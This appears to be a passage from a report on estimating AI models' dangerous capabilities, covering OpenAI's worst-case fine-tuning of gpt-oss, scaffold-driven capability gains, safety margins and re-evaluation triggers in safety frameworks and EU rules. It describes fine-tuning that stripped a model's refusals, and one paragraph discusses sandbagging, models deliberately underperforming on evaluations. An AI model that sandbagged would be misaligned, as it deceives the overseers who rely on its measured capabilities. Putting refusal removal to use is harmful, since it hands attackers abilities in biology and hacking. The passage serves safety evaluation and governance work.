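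A developer that tests only the version it plans to publish can therefore miss much of what outsiders will be able to do. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to try to measure the worst case. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the company's "High" threshold for biological, chemical or cyber risk, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

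*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, in which researchers played an attacker with strong technical skills, suitable data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they first trained the model to comply with dangerous requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero with little effect on its general ability. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking, on 264 capture-the-flag exercises.

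OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model it had judged to be below the High threshold, and with the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. If the retrained gpt-oss scored below o3, OpenAI could argue that it was also below the threshold.

The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On one set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the version intended for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the experts' baseline of 20 percent. It still did worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In OpenAI's tests, the retrained version scored one point above o3 on one benchmark and below it on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek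 R1 with a browser.

Retraining added much less to the model's hacking ability. Its score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so retraining had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general problems such as poor use of time, mistakes with tools and giving up too early. Other techniques, including a different form of fine-tuning and choosing among several proposed actions, added no more than 4 points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75 percent of them. They expect that needing so many attempts would deter attackers who have to go unnoticed.

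OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High capability in either area. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before retraining. But on a new set of laboratory problems that was not available online, even the original gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models. Wallace and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the release may have slightly increased the biological risk from open models.

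The study has several weaknesses as an estimate of the worst case. The training dataset was fairly small and included no examples of unknown flaws in real software. The scaffolds were basic, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the work among subagents or adding specialist tools might have improved the results. AISI later found that models were better at hacking when given much larger token budgets. Attackers using newer scaffolds may get better results from the model than OpenAI's team did in 2025, although many will probably move to a stronger open model instead.

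The comparison with other open models is biased in the opposite direction. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models, so they underestimated what an attacker could already get from them. This makes the retrained gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. OpenAI also had an interest in the result because it wanted to release the model. However, publishing the design lets others judge whether the effort was adequate.

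Removing dangerous material from the training data might offer protection that fine-tuning can't easily undo. OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several collections related to biology, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Halving a collection is a much milder step, though, than removing its harmful parts. AISI cites early evidence that removal can keep a model from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones, but considers it unclear how well this works in practice.

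Tests of newer open models suggest that OpenAI's reassuring result for hacking no longer applies to open models in general. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 2026 without special effort to improve their performance, and safeguards hardly impeded AISI's work. In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, for about $1,000 each. The models in these tests had not been retrained for attacks, so a worst-case study might find greater capabilities.

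### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models usually reach a given level of ability some months after the best closed models. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its general capabilities index. The difference in score was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months, so by this measure the lag had grown slightly.

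AISI found that open models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a long attack against a simulated company network, it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. The network result is weaker evidence because AISI had few such simulations. Raising the token limit on the short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million didn't change which closed models were comparable. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch's own index of hacking ability.

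An average lag may not hold after a sudden advance. AISI warned that its figures do not predict when open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made some of the largest jumps it had measured. Kimi K3 was still significantly behind the strongest closed models in July, when UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model set a new high for open models and that its safeguards did not block offensive work.

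The choice of test can raise or lower these estimates. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, objects that CAISI and Epoch AI run coding tasks with only a command line and a simple loop, which could make open models look weaker than they are because developers train them in fuller scaffolds such as Claude Code or OpenCode. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two, but that private tests may exaggerate it when the companies hosting an open model run it poorly.

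### Thresholds that depend on what is already available

The lag between closed and open models affects how long a closed model's safeguards can limit access to a new ability. Suppose a developer releases a hosted model in January with a dangerous ability that no open model has. If open models trail by six months, people can get that ability in July without defeating the developer's safeguards. AISI calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare, for example by using the closed model to find and repair flaws.

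Open models can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who criticises the open release of dangerous capabilities, considers this overstated because attackers can change their methods faster than organisations such as hospitals can respond.

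Some release decisions depend partly on whether a model adds much to the risk from models people can already use. A model that would have added a lot of risk in January may add little in August, after open models have caught up, even though its abilities are just as dangerous. The argument for releasing it is that withholding it would prevent little harm and would deny people the benefits of an open model, which they can run privately and adapt to their own work.

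Such a rule can permit a large increase in risk through a series of small steps. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a dangerous-capability test, serious danger begins at 60, and a developer may release any model that scores no more than 5 points above the best one available. Four successive releases could then reach 60 without breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

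The result also depends on which models count as available. An open model that is only as capable as a hosted one still offers that capability without the host's filters or monitoring. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model, which helped it judge gpt-oss's absolute level of ability. It also compared gpt-oss with other open models, which was a better guide to what releasing the weights would add.

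## How much of this can be anticipated before release?

Many of the gains described so far came from things a developer could have tried before release, such as a larger token budget, a better scaffold or a version of the model without refusals. A developer can also estimate what particular attackers could achieve. Developers can't test methods that nobody has invented yet, but they can leave a safety margin for later improvements or try to forecast them.

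### Stronger elicitation by the developer

Refusals are the easiest obstacle to remove. A developer can train a "helpful-only" version of its model, which complies with harmful requests, and run the dangerous-capability tests on that version. It can then fine-tune the model on tasks like those in the tests, try several scaffolds and raise the token budget.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, propose that when the attackers are sophisticated, evaluators should keep revising their prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little improvement. Ideally, they should also know of no other approach that would predictably bring a large gain. They make these revisions on a separate set of practice tasks to avoid picking a scaffold that did well on the test only by luck.

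Running many configurations can be inexpensive. Testing four scaffolds on 100 tasks, with five attempts at each task, takes 2,000 runs. These would cost about $20,000 at $10 per run, the average AISI paid with a limit of 50 million tokens per run. Building good scaffolds and fine-tuning the model take skilled people and time, which are probably scarcer than money in the weeks before a release.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared eight companies' disclosures about elicitation and found that three had described their methods.

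| Company and model | Extra computation | Scaffolds, tools and prompts | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits in hacking tests; five attempts at long virology questions | Context resets and automatic summaries; code editor and terminal; prompts revised after studying failures | Yes, in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
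| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 12 attempts at hacking exercises | Tools in hacking tests; scaffolds and prompts "where relevant" | Yes, but without saying in which tests |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests | Scaffolds with reflection loops; tools; prompt engineering | Not listed |

The institute found no mention of elicitation methods for Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. These companies may have done work they didn't publish. Listing a method also doesn't show how well a company used it. OpenAI disclosed using tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts for GPT-5, but Irregular still saw the model abandon promising leads that a better scaffold might have made it follow.

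System cards from 2026 show why developers test more than one version of a model. In July, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the level needed to run an influence campaign on its own, and that the fully trained version continued to refuse. Only the first result would still hold if someone got round the refusals, because it concerns the model's ability rather than its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes one model released in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and hacking, so testing Fable alone on those tasks would show little about what the underlying model can do.

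A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade them for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low effort. The sample included runs by a helpful-only version and two partly trained ones. This grading can catch crude underperformance, but a grader may not notice a deliberate mistake that looks honest.

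### Contests and outside evaluators

A single team tends to miss ways to improve a model's performance. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, cite two cases in hacking. With straightforward changes to the agent, Google's Project Zero raised the success rates originally reported for Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark from 5 to 100 percent on one kind of memory flaw and from 24 to 76 percent on another. On another benchmark, GPT-4o's reported score was at most 40 percent until Palisade Research, where Petrov and Volkov work, spent five weeks on elicitation and reached 92 percent.

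Petrov and Volkov tried paying outsiders to compete. In March 2025, AI agents and about 400 human teams had 48 hours to solve 20 hacking challenges, with $7,500 in prizes. Petrov and Volkov had chosen the difficulty so that one of their own agents would solve about half. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven agents in the contest solved 19 each. One of those four had taken about 500 hours to develop, another had taken 17, and a third was Claude Code with a prompt for this kind of challenge.

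A harder contest in the same month had 62 challenges. The best outside agent solved 20, while Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2. About two-thirds of the challenges required working with external machines, which Palisade had not designed its scaffold to do. If Palisade had been the only tester, it would have reported a success rate of 8 percent instead of 32 percent.

Contests also have limitations. Petrov and Volkov invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents and none took part, although another volunteered. Companies that already sell a good system have little reason to reveal what it can do, so even the winning score is a lower bound. The standings rank whole agents and don't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. To hold a contest before release, a developer would have to give outsiders access to the unreleased model, or use an older model and assume that the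 winning methods carry over.

Most developers that want outside help give a few evaluators private access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that these evaluators often get too little time and access to do much elicitation. AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some assessments last more than 20 working days, which leaves time to design new tests and fix faulty ones.

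Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the model. With black-box access, evaluators can only send inputs and read outputs, though the developer may let them use a helpful-only version or switch off the filters. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets evaluators examine the model's internal workings and fine-tune it. Evaluators who can't fine-tune the model can't imitate an attacker who retrains it, so black-box tests are a poor basis for deciding whether to publish weights. Developers worry that deeper access could leak trade secrets or help someone steal the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers could manage most of this risk with controlled interfaces and the confidentiality rules that auditors follow in other industries.

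### A realistic attacker instead of a ceiling

Even with outside help, a developer is unlikely to find the upper limit of what a model could ever do. Goemans and colleagues (2026) call that limit "an increasingly elusive target" and say developers are moving to the narrower question of what an attacker with given resources could get from the model in a given time. Testers then have to match the attacker's skill, money and time, but don't have to outdo every other researcher.

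Redwood Research explains when such a test is convincing. Suppose the attackers of concern are terrorists acting alone, and the developer employs 100 full-time contractors to imitate them. The contractors outnumber the likely attackers and are probably more skilled, so the attackers would probably fail at anything the contractors fail to do. The contractors can also read the same published methods as the terrorists, so they can stay ahead if they repeat the work as new methods appear.

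Attackers differ in how much computing they can afford, so a single published score would be wrong for some of them. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a model's score over a wide range of token budgets. Results at the high end indicate what a well-funded group could do, and those at the low end indicate what someone with little money could do.

Companies have begun to write this standard into their policies, but without much detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a set of ratings, gives one policy 75 percent for matching its elicitation to the efforts of likely attackers. It also notes that the policy leaves out what resources the company assumes attackers have and how much computation the company spends on fine-tuning.

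The harder problem is that the tools available to an attacker change. RAND, a research organisation, once found that people attempting hacking challenges got no statistically significant help from AI and almost never solved the harder ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, which solved every one in less than an hour with little guidance. The comparison can't show how much the scaffold contributed, because RAND had changed both the models and the software and had largely removed the human from the work, but it does show how quickly an estimate of what a novice can do goes out of date. A novice with the same skills and money could now download a much better agent. A description of a realistic attacker therefore needs to specify a date and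 allow for the tools that will be public by then.

### Safety margins

Developers can make that allowance by acting before a model's score reaches the capability threshold. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed such a "safety buffer", in which a developer would restrict a model if later enhancements were projected to bring it to a dangerous level. The difficulty is deciding how large the buffer should be.

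Suppose a model scores 30 percent on a dangerous-capability test and the threshold is 50 percent, so the margin is 20 points. The largest scaffold effect in Starace's experiment, for Claude Opus 4.7 on harder general-assistant tasks, was 28 points. If outsiders could get the same gain here, the model would reach

30 + 28 = 58 percent

and the margin would fail. To absorb a gain of that size, the developer would have to apply stronger protections from 22 percent upwards, including to many models that outsiders would never bring to 50.

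But there is no good reason to expect 28 points in particular, because Starace found that scaffold effects varied with the model and task difficulty. The effect for GPT-5.5 on the same questions was only 6 points, which would leave the margin intact.

It isn't even clear how to apply this result to another test. Opus failed 44 percent of the harder questions in its worst scaffold and 16 percent in its best, so the better scaffold added 28 points, or eliminated about 64 percent of the failures. Both are reasonable ways to describe the result. But if a model scores 30 percent on a hacking test, adding 28 points would raise its score to 58 percent, while eliminating 64 percent of its failures would raise it to about 75 percent.

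If a developer had tested with the best of Starace's scaffolds, its results would already include that gain. A hacking agent may also benefit more from a debugger or a larger budget than from whatever helps with web searches.

A developer would do better to measure the gap on its own dangerous-capability tests. It could take last year's model, run it in the best scaffolds published since, and compare the results with the score it recorded before release. If the old model has gone from 20 to 32 percent, 12 points is a more relevant starting figure than one from GAIA, though the new model may respond differently. The margin must also cover chance. On a test of 100 independent tasks, a score of 30 percent has a standard error of

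√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 4.6 points

so the true success rate could plausibly be 9 points higher, which takes up almost half of the 20-point margin before anyone improves the scaffold.

The margin has to last until the developer can test again and act on the result. A company that hosts its model and retests it every few months can use a smaller margin than one that publishes weights, because the second company has to allow for all the frameworks and elicitation methods people will invent while copies remain in use.

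### Forecasting the gains

If gains followed a steady trend, a developer could set the margin by calculating how much a model would improve in a year. In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate that trend for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They were thinking mainly of open or stolen models, which people can keep improving indefinitely.

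They took compute-equivalent gains for about twenty techniques, mostly from Davidson and colleagues, and adjusted each by judgement to fit an "average task". They then guessed how well the techniques within each category work together. This gave them a total for each of five categories: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing between solutions, and better training data. To combine the categories, they ranked the totals from largest to smallest, *C*₀ to *C*₄, and gave each one less weight than the one before:

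total gain = *C*₀ × *C*₁^*M* × *C*₂^(*M*²) × *C*₃^(*M*³) × *C*₄^(*M*⁴)

Lifland and colleagues set *M* to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the gains multiply in full and 0 means only the largest counts. When they repeated the calculation for successive dates, the trend was that a year of new techniques helped about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute.

The result depends heavily on *M*, which they call arbitrary. The totals in their table for late 2023 are 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. These combine to a gain of about 45,000-fold with *M* at 0.6, about 1,200-fold at 0.3, and 2.4 million-fold at 0.8. The yearly trend varies less, from about fourfold to fortyfold, but that range is still too wide for setting a margin.

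Lifland and colleagues acknowledge other problems with the trend. The techniques came from papers on different models, so the trend doesn't follow any single model over time. Newer techniques often use more computation, which makes progress look faster than it would with a fixed amount. The trend also omits techniques whose gains nobody could quantify. The researchers concluded that the data were insufficient and that someone needed to run experiments, and they recommended that later work forecast performance directly. They did not check the trend against later results.

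Pimpale and colleagues directly forecast how well the best model available in January 2026 would score on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 beat that forecast by about 23 points, though contamination may have raised its score. A developer setting a margin also needs to know how much one particular model will improve, which this forecast doesn't cover.

In 2026, Goemans and colleagues judged that safety decisions could not yet rely heavily on forecasts. They consider inference gains the most promising to forecast, because performance often follows a regular curve as computation increases. A developer can fit that curve to low-compute runs and check it with a few high-compute ones, but nobody can run the same check on a scaffold that doesn't exist yet.

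### The inability argument

These uncertainties matter because developers often justify a release by saying that the model can't do something dangerous. In engineering, a written argument that a system is safe, together with its evidence, is called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one for a current model, based on an "inability argument" that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries.

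The 2024 template by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues works this out for hacking. One of its examples is a person without technical training who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice security specialist could. In simplified form, the argument needs four premises:

1. The developer has identified the least demanding attacks that would cause unacceptable harm.
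2. Anyone who could carry out such an attack with the model could also use it to reach a certain score on the test tasks.
3. The model scored below that level.
4. The testers got as much out of the model as the attacker could.

A new scaffold breaks the fourth premise because the testers' configuration is no longer as good as the attacker's. The recorded score is still correct, and the tasks may still be good substitutes for the attack. In the notation used earlier, the developer has shown that *P*(*c*₀) is below the threshold, but the argument holds only if the maximum of *P*(*c*) over *U* is below it. Each published method can add a configuration to *U*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that third parties have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater hacking ability in some models than pre-release tests had measured.

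If the developer tested the model without safeguards, a new way around its refusals does not undermine the argument, which never relied on those refusals. Fine-tuning still can, however, if someone has better training material than the testers had. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a state with a private database of software flaws.

Their template is meant to keep the fourth premise true by having evaluators watch public leaderboards and code repositories for new methods, and by setting thresholds low enough to leave room for some improvement. It also calls for written procedures for revising the case and for taking the model offline. They acknowledge that some people will hide their improvements, that harm could come before anyone notices a change, and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. A company that has published a model's weights can't withdraw them,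 so it has to anticipate more in its argument from the start.

### Does the base model set a limit?

The fourth premise is easier to defend if the underlying model firmly limits what any scaffold can achieve. As an extreme example, Lifland and colleagues think it would be practically impossible to make GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, match GPT-4 at competitive programming. That would keep GPT-2's compute-equivalent gain on that task below 10,000-fold. Their formula already gives a larger total for the techniques available in late 2023, which is a good reason not to extrapolate the trend. Small open-weight models failed the more demanding tests of reproducing known software flaws, which also suggests a limit.

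Goemans and colleagues reply that cheap improvements let more people do harm even if the limit stays where it is. This reply is strongest when the threshold concerns what a novice could do, because the novice may be far below the limit and an agent available for free can close much of the distance. The objection also has a practical difficulty, because a developer needs to know how far its test result is from the limit, not just that a limit exists.

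The objection is most useful for models far from a threshold. If a model fails even the easiest hacking exercises with good tools, a large budget and no refusals, a new scaffold is unlikely to make it dangerous within a few months. This prediction is much less certain for a model that solves the easy exercises but fails the long ones for lack of time or memory, because better scaffolds and larger budgets supply both.

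## Which events oblige a developer to evaluate again?

A safety margin has to last until the developer next evaluates the model, so its size depends on when that will be. A trigger is an event or date that obliges a developer to evaluate a model again. Some rules set a date, such as six months after the last evaluation. Others require a new evaluation after a change in the model, such as further training. A few require one after a change in the outside world, such as a new scaffold, a published way around the safeguards or an attack in which someone used the model.

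In the earlier example, a developer's model solved 22 of 100 hacking exercises before release. Eight months after release, it solved 47 in a security firm's scaffold, above the threshold of 40. A rule that requires new tests only when the model changes would not require one here, because the model stayed the same. If the developer tested every six months, it would discover the problem in month 12, about four months after the scaffold appeared. If it tested every three months, it would find out in month 9. If useful scaffolds appear at random times, the average wait for the next test is half the interval between tests. A rule based on outside events could require a test immediately, but only if the developer notices the scaffold and realises what it can do.

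### The European Union's Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains some of the most detailed triggers for re-evaluation. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted the chapter. The European Commission (2025) says companies can rely on it to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act for models with "systemic risk", the most advanced ones. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

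Companies that don't sign the code must still obey the Act, but *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can demonstrate compliance in other ways. It states that the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls.

The chapter applies to models, not to the systems people build with them. But its preamble calls for assessments to consider, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the software that others may build around a model and the computing power available to run it. A company therefore can't leave a scaffold out of its assessment just because someone else built it.

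Measure 1.2 requires companies to run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose and justify. These can be based on time, training compute, inference compute, who has access to the model, or its affordances (roughly, what its tools and surroundings let it do). A company could choose to test whenever a public scaffold beats the company's own score by five points. But if it chose only dates and amounts of training compute, a new scaffold would not trigger a lighter-touch evaluation.

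Measure 3.5 requires companies to keep monitoring a model after release. The suggested methods include public leaderboards, rewards for reporting flaws, and watching software repositories, known malware and online forums. Any of these might reveal the security firm's scaffold. Companies must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as about as safe as an accepted reference model, or safer. These evaluators could try a new scaffold on a helpful-only version, which ordinary users can't do. The company can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

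A company must decide before release whether the risks are acceptable, and Measure 4.1 requires that decision to include a safety margin. The margin must account for later gains in capability, under-elicitation in the company's own tests, and the chance that people will get around the safeguards. The Code sets no figure for any of these.

The developer then explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. Under Measure 7.2, the report must include the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's justification would no longer hold. The developer in the example might write that its justification would no longer hold if any public scaffold lets the model solve 40 of the exercises. That is a precise trigger, whereas if it wrote only "a major advance in agent design", it could argue later that no such advance had happened.

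Measure 7.6 requires the company to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The table lists the five examples of such grounds and how each might apply to the new scaffold.

| Ground for an update | How the scaffold might meet it |
|---|---|
| A condition listed in the Model Report has come about | The company had listed a score of 40 with a public scaffold |
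| The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further training, extra tools or more inference compute | The scaffold adds a debugger and runs five attempts at once |
| People use the model, or build it into systems, in materially different ways | Many users adopt the scaffold |
| A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one | Someone uses the scaffold in an attack |
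| New developments undermine the evaluations or materially improve evaluation methods | A score of 47 casts doubt on a test that recorded 22 |

A new third-party scaffold can therefore oblige a company to reassess an unchanged model. Tools and inference compute are among the examples of how a model's capabilities can change, and the last ground would apply even if the company successfully argued that the scaffold had only revealed an existing ability and so hadn't changed the model's capabilities. A scaffold that raised the score from 22 to 25 would probably not require a reassessment, since the company's justification would still hold.

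The deadline for reassessment depends on who made the change. If the company adds a tool or retrains the model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the reassessment before customers get the new version. If an outsider publishes a scaffold, the company has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the problem. The Code doesn't specify a number of days. The company must send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

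Companies must also update the report at least every six months for any model that is among their most capable on the market. This update triggers evaluation because it must include the results of a full risk assessment, although the company can reuse parts that are still appropriate. The company can skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last report.

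The exemption for unchanged models could defeat much of the purpose of the six-month rule. If "capabilities" means only what is in the weights, a company that does not change its model never has to make the scheduled update to its report, however much outside scaffolds improve. The examples in Measure 7.6 support a broader reading, and the preamble calls for interpreting the rules in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. The deadline would be much more useful if the Commission clarified what "capabilities" covers.

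Outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether a company has complied. The AI Office receives the full Model Report, but the company has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A security firm that publishes a scaffold, for example, may never learn whether the developer tested its model with it.

### How Anthropic's triggers have changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) once had a re-evaluation trigger meant specifically for improvements in tools and fine-tuning, and the table shows how the policy has changed. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post from 2024, quotes the rules in the first two versions, and the last row comes from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

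| Version | Change in the model | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training | Every three months, to monitor improvements in fine-tuning, tools and similar methods |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A fourfold increase in effective compute since the last comprehensive assessment | Six months of accumulated post-training enhancements |
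| 3.4, July 2026 | Public release of a model significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public; similar rule for riskier internal models, with a 30-day deadline | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Effective compute combines the amount of computation used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. If a company trains with three times as much computation and its methods are three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. A scaffold built by someone else doesn't change this figure, so only the date in the first two versions could lead to a new test after such a scaffold appears.

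Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months after finishing a set of evaluations three days late. Its teams had still been refining their elicitation, and Anthropic said the longer interval would avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". It also disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and choosing the best of several answers, but it considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. Replying to the critical post, an Anthropic employee said more precisely that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better methods were unlikely to take them across.

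The post objected to the wording of the new interval as well as its length. Anthropic would "routinely" check whether six months had passed and, if so, carry out a comprehensive assessment. The post argued for a firm commitment to an assessment at least every six months, because a company can do a routine check late without clearly breaking its promise.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now argues that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for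 the industry. It also introduces Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from Anthropic's models.

Under Version 3.4, Anthropic must do an analysis outside the regular schedule only if it releases a more capable model or uses a riskier one internally. A new outside scaffold does not by itself require an extra analysis. But each Risk Report covers every model publicly available on a chosen date, including those unchanged since the last report. The report must set out the evidence about their capabilities, and Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. The policy does not require Anthropic to repeat old tests with the best new scaffolds, so a report could address a new scaffold through argument alone.

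A report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. If a scaffold appears just after the date a report covers, nearly seven months could pass before Anthropic has to discuss it.

Anthropic tests its safeguards more often than this. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes continual attempts to defeat them, partly by paying outsiders to report weaknesses. In October 2026, Anthropic completed an automated system to do the same, after comparing it with the rewards programme for its biological weapons filters. Anthropic may therefore learn of a better way around a filter well before the next Risk Report. These tests don't measure how much a new scaffold adds to the model's abilities.

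Judgements about whether a model has crossed a threshold can be uncertain even without a new scaffold. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered its July models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated AI research. METR had access to a private version of the report and other unpublished data.

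Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold for AI speeding up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based the decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In a system card from the day before, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The two documents are compatible because this threshold concerns the pace of a company's research, which no test of a single model can settle. Most thresholds for hacking and biological weapons concern what someone could do with a particular model, so new evidence about that model matters much more for those thresholds.

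### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (both from 2025 and listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*) set no fixed interval for retesting a released model. Both companies began with stricter rules. OpenAI's first version, from 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first, from 2024, aimed for one after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

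Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models, agents that substantially advance what AI can do, and updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as publishing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it, if the old evaluation no longer reasonably applies. Most of these events are OpenAI's own actions. When XBOW reported that GPT-5 had doubled the performance of its hacking platform, OpenAI hadn't changed the model or its terms of access, so the framework gave it no clear duty to test GPT-5 again.

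Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies more on a margin between an alert threshold and the dangerous level of capability. The company sets the threshold low enough that its tests give warning if a model might reach the dangerous level before the next evaluation. It may test more often if progress is too fast for that margin. Steady improvement in outside scaffolds would be a good reason to do so, but the company decides. It checks later versions of a released model for meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, but a third-party scaffold doesn't create a new version, so it wouldn't prompt this check.

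Both companies say they test with scaffolding, but this doesn't oblige them to repeat a test when someone builds a better scaffold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing significant decisions, which gives them flexibility but makes it harder for outsiders to hold them to account.

### State laws in the United States

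California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. An outside scaffold doesn't trigger this requirement because the developer hasn't modified the model. Large developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year, but this review covers the company's procedures and doesn't require new tests of each model. They also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, but these summaries don't cover what customers build.

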